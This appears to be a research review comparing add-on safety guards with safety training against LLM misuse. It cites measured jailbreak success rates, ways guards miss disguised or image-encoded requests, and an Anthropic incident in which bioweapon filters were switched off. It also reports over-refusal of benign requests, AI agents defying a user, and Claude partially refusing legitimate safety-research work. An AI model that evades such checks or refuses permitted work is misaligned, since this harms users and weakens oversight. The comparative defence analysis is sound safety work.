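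An answer can be explicit even when the request is not. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) describes harmful tasks that looked like ordinary work. Four defences that check the request blocked none of them, but Qwen3Guard flagged an average of 94.4% of the chat answers. Checking the answer may also work for softly worded requests, since a dangerous answer has to contain the details that make it dangerous.

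Checking both requests and answers can help because the two checks are applied to different text. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, ran the same filter on requests, on answers and on both. Filtering both exposed users to fewer harmful answers than filtering answers alone. But filtering answers alone gave users the largest number of replies that were both safe and relevant, partly because the model responded safely to many harmful requests on its own, and filtering requests blocked some of those replies.

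A guard that reads the answer may still base its verdict on the request. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*) tested their answer guard on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. The first version classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. In its training data, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well by judging only the prompt. A guard like this could miss a harmful answer to an innocent-sounding request. Lenin and colleagues trained it further on matched answers designed to expose the mistake, which reduced false alarms by 38% and improved overall accuracy. A simpler way to avoid the problem is to show the guard only the answer, but it then lacks the context of the request.

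A model may also be lenient when it checks its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) had models rate the risk of an action both as an unlabelled proposal and as their own earlier output, and reports that they rate it as less risky when it is presented as their own. A fresh call that doesn't mention who wrote the answer should reduce this bias, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about what is harmful. Using another model from the same developer may not correct it either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges accept wrong answers when they make the same error themselves, and that they overrate models from their own provider most.

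The missing experiment would take fairly little work. Researchers could take Gemma's answers to the 340 indirect requests, ask Gemma in a fresh call whether each one is harmful, and do the same with harmless answers to measure false alarms. Karne offers the answers on request, so researchers would not need to generate them again. An operator can run the same test on another model by sampling its answers to harmful requests, keeping the ones a judge rates as harmful, and counting how many the proposed check catches.

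## Add-on checks compared with training the model

A developer who controls a model's weights can respond to harmful answers by training the model further instead of adding a check around it. Almost every model in public use already has some safety training, so a check usually supplements training rather than replacing it. Operators need to know what a check adds to the existing training, and developers need to know whether more training would make the check unnecessary.

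### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test sends the same requests to the same model under four conditions: no defence, the check only, the training only, and both together. The value of the check to a trained model is then

$$\text{reduction due to the check} = a_{\text{training}} - a_{\text{both}}$$

where each $a$ is an attack success rate. A study that omits the combined condition can't supply this figure. Suppose 40% of attacks succeed against the undefended model, 10% with the check only and 5% with the training only. The check alone lets a quarter of the otherwise successful attacks through. If it also misses a quarter of those that survive training, the combination leaves 1.25%. If the attacks that survive training are the ones that fool the check, the combination leaves nearly 5%, and the check is worth almost nothing. Karne's finding that guards tend to miss the requests Gemma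 answers makes a disappointing result plausible.

The comparison should also report each condition's cost and its refusal rate for benign requests, because a defence can reduce attack success while making the model refuse many more benign requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this result for a model with 8 billion weights fine-tuned on jailbreak prompts alone. Attack success on one test set fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but refusals of benign prompts that resembled jailbreaks rose from about 20% to between 74% and 84%, and refusals of plain benign prompts rose from 4.5% to at least 32%.

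Tests must also give the check only the text it would see in real use. WildGuard blocked fewer than a third of the disguised requests that Zhang and colleagues sent it. It blocked 98% when the test gave it the plain request behind each one, which no real system would have. For another defence, the largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3 when the test used the attacker's text. The mistake is easy to make because that defence's published code has only one prompt field, with nothing to mark whether the text in it came from the attacker or the benchmark.

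### Studies that cover part of the design

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". No published study appears to report all four conditions for misuse of a single model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed come close, because they tested the same safeguards on Vicuna-7B and on Llama-2-7b-chat, which has stronger safety training. One safeguard, which works like SmoothLLM, cut attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 65%, but in a test on identical inputs it did not reduce attack success on Llama 2. The add-on's value therefore depended on the model, as it did with the Enmo Safety wrapper. But the models differ in more than safety training, so this isn't a clean comparison. Kim and colleagues' comparison of self-refinement with a safety-trained Llama 2 has the same weakness.

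Other studies compare defences on the same base model but leave out a condition. In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and compared them with the original models and with CAST, which steers an unchanged model towards refusal at run time. They also tested over-refusal and general ability. They did not test fine-tuning and CAST together, and CAST changes how the model answers instead of checking its answers. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) compares self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own output, with several separate guards around the same model. The most consistent guard, NVIDIA's NemoGuard, won two comparisons, lost three and tied one, and needed another 8 billion weights in memory. These results help an operator choose between add-ons, but not decide between an add-on and training.

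*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. OpenAI trained one to refuse harmful requests and the other to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. Testing each model with and without an add-on check would give four conditions and show which kind of training leaves more harmful answers for the check to catch.

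System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes compare a trained model with and without its safeguards. VentureBeat reports such a comparison from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of prompt injection through a graphical interface, an attack succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded even without safeguards, so adding them could not improve the result. The figures show how much the setting matters, though they concern hijacked agents rather than misuse by the user.

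Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, are another such pair, but neither shows what the model would do without safety training. Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. *Claude Code*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 96.7% of malicious coding tasks without an added reminder, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.9% with one. The figures don't show how much the reminder helped Sonnet, or whether it would have helped Mythos Preview.

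### Training a model to check itself

Some developers train the model to do the check itself. *SELF-GUARD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines safety training with filtering because each has weaknesses. Safety training doesn't always stop new attacks and can reduce a model's performance, while separate filters stop only some harmful output and need extra computation. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model to review each answer it writes and tag it as harmful or harmless. They reported that this was effective against jailbreaks and did not degrade performance. The tag comes after the answer, so code outside the model still has to read it and withhold harmful answers. This makes Self-Guard part training and part add-on, like Anthropic's self-assessment.

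Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, moved the decision to block into the model as well. Their method, Answer-Then-Check, trains a model to follow three steps:

1. It summarises the answer it would give, in one to five sentences, even if that answer would be harmful.
2. It compares the summary with its safety policies and writes an analysis.
3. It writes the full answer if the summary is safe, and refuses if it isn't.

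The provider can hide the first two steps, so the user sees only the result. The method assumes that a draft of the answer will usually reveal the harm, even though a jailbreak can disguise the request.

The training set contains 80,426 examples, and 56% of them are benign. The benign examples include 29,072 requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which teach the model not to refuse a request because of its style alone. For about 500 examples on self-harm, Cao and colleagues replaced the refusal with a supportive reply.

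They trained one version of each model to reproduce the examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They trained the other with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when Llama Guard judged both its draft and its final answer safe, and when the model answered benign requests.

### Answer-Then-Check against a separate guard

Cao and colleagues compared their method with 13 others. In one of these, Llama Guard 3 checked answers from the original models, which had some safety training but not the new training, and blocked those it classified as harmful. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack figures are averages over seven kinds of jailbreak and the same harmful requests asked without a jailbreak.

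| Defence | Harmful requests that succeed | Benign requests refused | Average score in maths, coding and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 34.7% | 7.4% | 61.8% |
| Llama Guard on the answers | 12.9% | 7.5% | 61.6% |
| Training on 262,000 ordinary safety examples | 15.1% | 7.7% | 54.4% |
| STAIR-DPO, another method that trains safety reasoning | 5.4% | 23.0% | 61.4% |
| Answer-Then-Check, supervised | 4.2% | 5.0% | 59.8% |
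| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 0.4% | 3.2% | 57.6% |

The attack figures come from the HarmBench classifier, which was not used in training. Cao and colleagues also used Llama Guard as a judge, but they had already used it to filter the training data and supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, with 13.1% of harmful requests succeeding against the separate guard and 4.5% against the supervised model.

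However, the guard did better than the supervised model against GPTFuzzer, which rewrites stock jailbreak templates. The guard let through 0.3% of these attacks, compared with about 4% for the supervised model. The guard did worst on attacks in which another model rewords the request until it works. One of these, TAP, succeeded 28.4% of the time against the guard and 10.9% against the supervised model. This fits Karne's finding that guards rely on explicit wording.

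Part of the guard's disadvantage may come from its input. When Llama Guard acted as judge, it rated 21.9% of the protected system's replies unsafe, although it had let the same replies through as checker. This is probably because the checker was given each reply with the jailbreak, while the judge was given it with the plain request. If so, giving the checker only the reply could have narrowed the gap without any training.

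Cao and colleagues conclude that run-time methods alone are insufficient and that safety training is necessary. As evidence, they tested two large models against two kinds of jailbreak after adding a prompt that put safety first. The prompt cut attack success against DeepSeek V3 from 65% to 20% but raised refusals of benign requests from 7% to 19%. Against the supervised version of Llama, 7% of the same attacks succeeded. However, none of the 13 alternatives prompts the untrained model to draft, judge and then answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from training and how much from the procedure.

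It also doesn't test the guard together with a trained model. On the untrained Llama model, the guard let through about 37% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If it did equally well on the supervised model, attack success would fall from 4.2% to about 1.6%. The guard could easily do worse, since the remaining attacks have already got past a safety analysis. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, the guard could lower attack success by at most 0.4 percentage points.

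The defences could also be combined by having a separate checker read the hidden draft. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring hidden reasoning because it can reveal a harmful answer even when the visible reply is encoded or translated. They add that hidden reasoning doesn't have to follow users' instructions about style, which could make it harder for an attacker to disguise. Such monitoring suits the supervised version of Answer-Then-Check. The checker may find less in drafts from the reinforcement-learning version, because the reward used to train it also makes the drafts safe.

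### Speed of repair

An operator can rewrite a classifier prompt or adjust a threshold without changing the main model. *DecipherGuard* (2025) gives this as a major advantage of external guards, which work with many models, whereas safety fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new version. Probes, however, are each tied to one model. Guards that need training take longer to fix, but a developer can still replace them separately, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

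Retraining the main model doesn't always take much data. Training on only 500 Answer-Then-Check examples made 89% of Qwen's replies safe in a smaller set of tests, compared with 94% after training on the full dataset and 49% before training. Most of the delay in a commercial release may therefore come from testing the new weights for side effects. An operator who rents a model can't retrain it and has to wait for the provider to do so.

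### Cost

Training is mostly a one-off cost, while a check adds a cost to every request. If training costs $T$ and adds nothing to each request, and a check costs $c$ per request, training becomes cheaper after $T/c$ requests. At Qwen3Guard's unbatched price of $86 per million answers, a $10,000 training project would become cheaper than the check after about 116 million answers. Batching the checks would lower their price and make the break-even point much higher.

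A model trained to reason about safety also takes more computation to run. On a set of maths problems, Answer-Then-Check increased the average length of Qwen's responses from 550 tokens to 911 and the total running time by a third. A separate guard can add far less overhead. On harmful requests, the trained model was almost four times faster than the original, which often wrote long harmful answers. However, such requests are a small share of normal traffic.

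Cao and colleagues therefore added 1,000 ordinary examples that teach the model to answer directly when a request doesn't need a check. With this change, Qwen's maths responses averaged 600 tokens, and its overall safety stayed about the same. How many tokens a trained-in check adds thus depends on how well the model learns when to skip it.

### Effects on ordinary requests

A check that only blocks doesn't change the answers it lets through. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the guard reduced Llama's average score in maths, coding and general knowledge by 0.3 points, because it wrongly blocked a few answers to general knowledge questions. Supervised Answer-Then-Check training reduced the score by 2.1 points and reinforcement learning by 4.3. These losses affect every user, including those who never ask about anything sensitive.

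Training did better on over-refusal. Both trained versions refused fewer benign requests than the original Llama model. No blocking check can achieve this, because it can't restore an answer that the model has refused to write. The high proportion of benign examples in the training data probably explains much of why these versions did better than the model in *Self-Mined Hardness*, which over-refused badly. Karne had to balance the training data similarly when retraining guards.

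Training can also improve the reply to a harmful or sensitive request. On 153 prompts about self-harm, two judge models preferred the supervised model's reply over the guard-protected system's in 70% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the base model. Someone asking about self-harm may need support more than a refusal. An add-on could also improve the reply by having the model rewrite it, as in self-refinement, but that takes further model calls.

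### New attacks

Neither approach reliably handles unfamiliar attacks. Answer-Then-Check's training set included jailbreaks from three automated methods but not from TAP, and the supervised model still resisted TAP much better than the original did. But TAP resembles one of the methods in the training set, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation. In *HARC*, training brought the model's harm and refusal signals together for most attacks, but the model still internally represented requests hidden in code as benign. A guard trained on familiar attacks can likewise miss unfamiliar ones.

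The main difference is that an add-on can block a newly discovered attack while the developer prepares new training. If the developer has kept logs, a new checker can also search old conversations for the attack, whereas retraining affects only future answers.

### Where each defence applies

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so a company that copies the model to its own computers keeps the effects of that training but not the provider's filters. But anyone who can change the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Cao and colleagues used such a model, Dolphin, to write the harmful draft answers in their dataset. Dolphin's makers had removed refusals and similar alignment data from its fine-tuning data.

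Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning WildGuard, a guard model, on ordinary instruction data raised its attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1% and worsened results in 14 of 22 categories of harm. Operators who adapt a model or a guard to their own task should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.

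A model trained to refuse harmful requests may not do so in every setting. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, it found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. According to the news site The Decoder, the company concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective with graphical interfaces.

An add-on protects only the traffic that passes through it, and only the parts it can read. Zhang and colleagues turned 100 plainly worded harmful requests into images. WildGuard blocked all 100 as text but none as images, because it never received the images. One model that readily answered such requests gave harmful answers to 60% of them with no defence, about the same with either of two text-only guards, and 2% with a guard that could read images.

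### The chats that bypassed Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

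The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that a marker intended for internal use switched off both the blocking for these chats and the logging that would have sent suspicious ones for review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many vendors' screening could not have stopped someone who wanted to build a bioweapon.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic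 considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion depends on Sonnet 5's first pass, since a harmful conversation it missed would probably not have reached a human reader. Refusal training didn't depend on the faulty marker, so it still applied. But the outcome isn't evidence that the training was enough, because there may have been few serious attempts for it to stop.

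The discovery led Anthropic to revise its February rating of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms when it made the original rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Most press coverage focused on the rating for harm caused by misaligned models, which also rose from very low to low. The Next Web attributes that change to incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to the missing filters.

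Anthropic said the gap made it more likely that similar undiscovered problems exist. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the main worry, and adds that there would be a good chance that anyone claiming to have beaten the classifiers had bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak. Tests of a classifier's detection rate can't reveal this kind of failure. An operator has to send known harmful requests through every route to the model and confirm that each one triggers a flag.

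### A stopgap or a permanent layer

Mariaccia and colleagues proposed self-checks as an interim measure, and later evidence partly supports this view. Answer-Then-Check suggests that training can remove much of the metacognitive incoherence that self-checks depend on, and also reduce over-refusal. Model developers already use some add-ons as temporary fixes. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it used the system prompt in its Claude app to address most of the model's weaknesses in conversations about suicide and self-harm while it worked on a fix in training. Developers who used the model outside the app did not automatically receive that prompt.

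Others see checks as a permanent layer of protection. Bengio and colleagues favour defence in depth because every current safeguard has flaws, and Timm and colleagues recommend it for security. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* treats training, monitoring and access control as separate kinds of protection, each with its own limitations. On this view, better training reduces the number of attacks that reach the check but never justifies removing it, because one successful attack could be catastrophic.

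The disagreement arises partly because people have different checks in mind. A self-check has less to add as training improves. There is a stronger case for permanently keeping a check that uses other information, such as an account's activity over a month or a record of what an agent did, because it can catch misuse that no single refusal could address. It is still unclear how much protection such a check adds to a well-trained model. Finding out requires testing the two together, which most studies have not done.

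Records of real misuse are also inconclusive. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not the more heavily safeguarded Fable. The extra safeguards may have deterred attackers, but Fable was available for only a small part of that period, and attackers may have had other reasons to choose the older models.

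### The argument that misuse training distorts behaviour

A third position is that training a model to resist misuse can itself cause harm. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, argues this from one incident, in which AI agents defied the author's cofounder. It reports no measurements.

simeon_c reasons that developers now train models to withstand persistent and sophisticated attempts to extract forbidden help, which is more resistance than any human has. Training this strong may make a model treat anything near the forbidden subject as a threat. It might then act against a legitimate user's wishes, for example during ordinary security work. The post argues that skilled attackers get past the safeguards anyway, so the public may bear this risk for little benefit. It recommends removing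 most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that end an agent's run. For biological weapons, it would keep the classifiers but drop the training.

Some evidence fits parts of the argument. In *Self-Mined Hardness*, training on harmful prompts greatly increased refusals of harmless ones, so the effects of such training can spread beyond their target. thezvi describes a case from Anthropic's report in which Claude, asked to help with a safety experiment, was willing to improve known methods of making models misaligned but not to invent new ones. Anthropic discovered the partial refusal three days later. Neither case shows a model pursuing its own aims against a user, and nobody has established that misuse training caused Claude's behaviour. Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in its automated tests of Mythos 5, but a general assessment could miss a problem that appears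 only near forbidden subjects.

The contractor chats are the strongest evidence against relying on biological-weapons classifiers alone. If Anthropic had dropped the corresponding training, a faulty marker would have left 133 million exchanges without either defence for up to eleven months. This objection doesn't apply to the post's cybersecurity proposal, which accepts more misuse in return for better-behaved models and wider access for defenders.

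simeon_c proposes experiments that could test the claim. In one, researchers would give a model tasks that range from clearly unrelated to cybersecurity to closely related, and count misaligned actions at each distance. simeon_c predicts a steep rise near the forbidden subject. In another, developers would vary the trained safeguards and the content filters independently, from none to very strict. This is the four-condition comparison with more settings and another outcome to measure. It would also test the post's more tentative suggestion that filters alone can distort behaviour, if an agent learns that triggering one ends its run.
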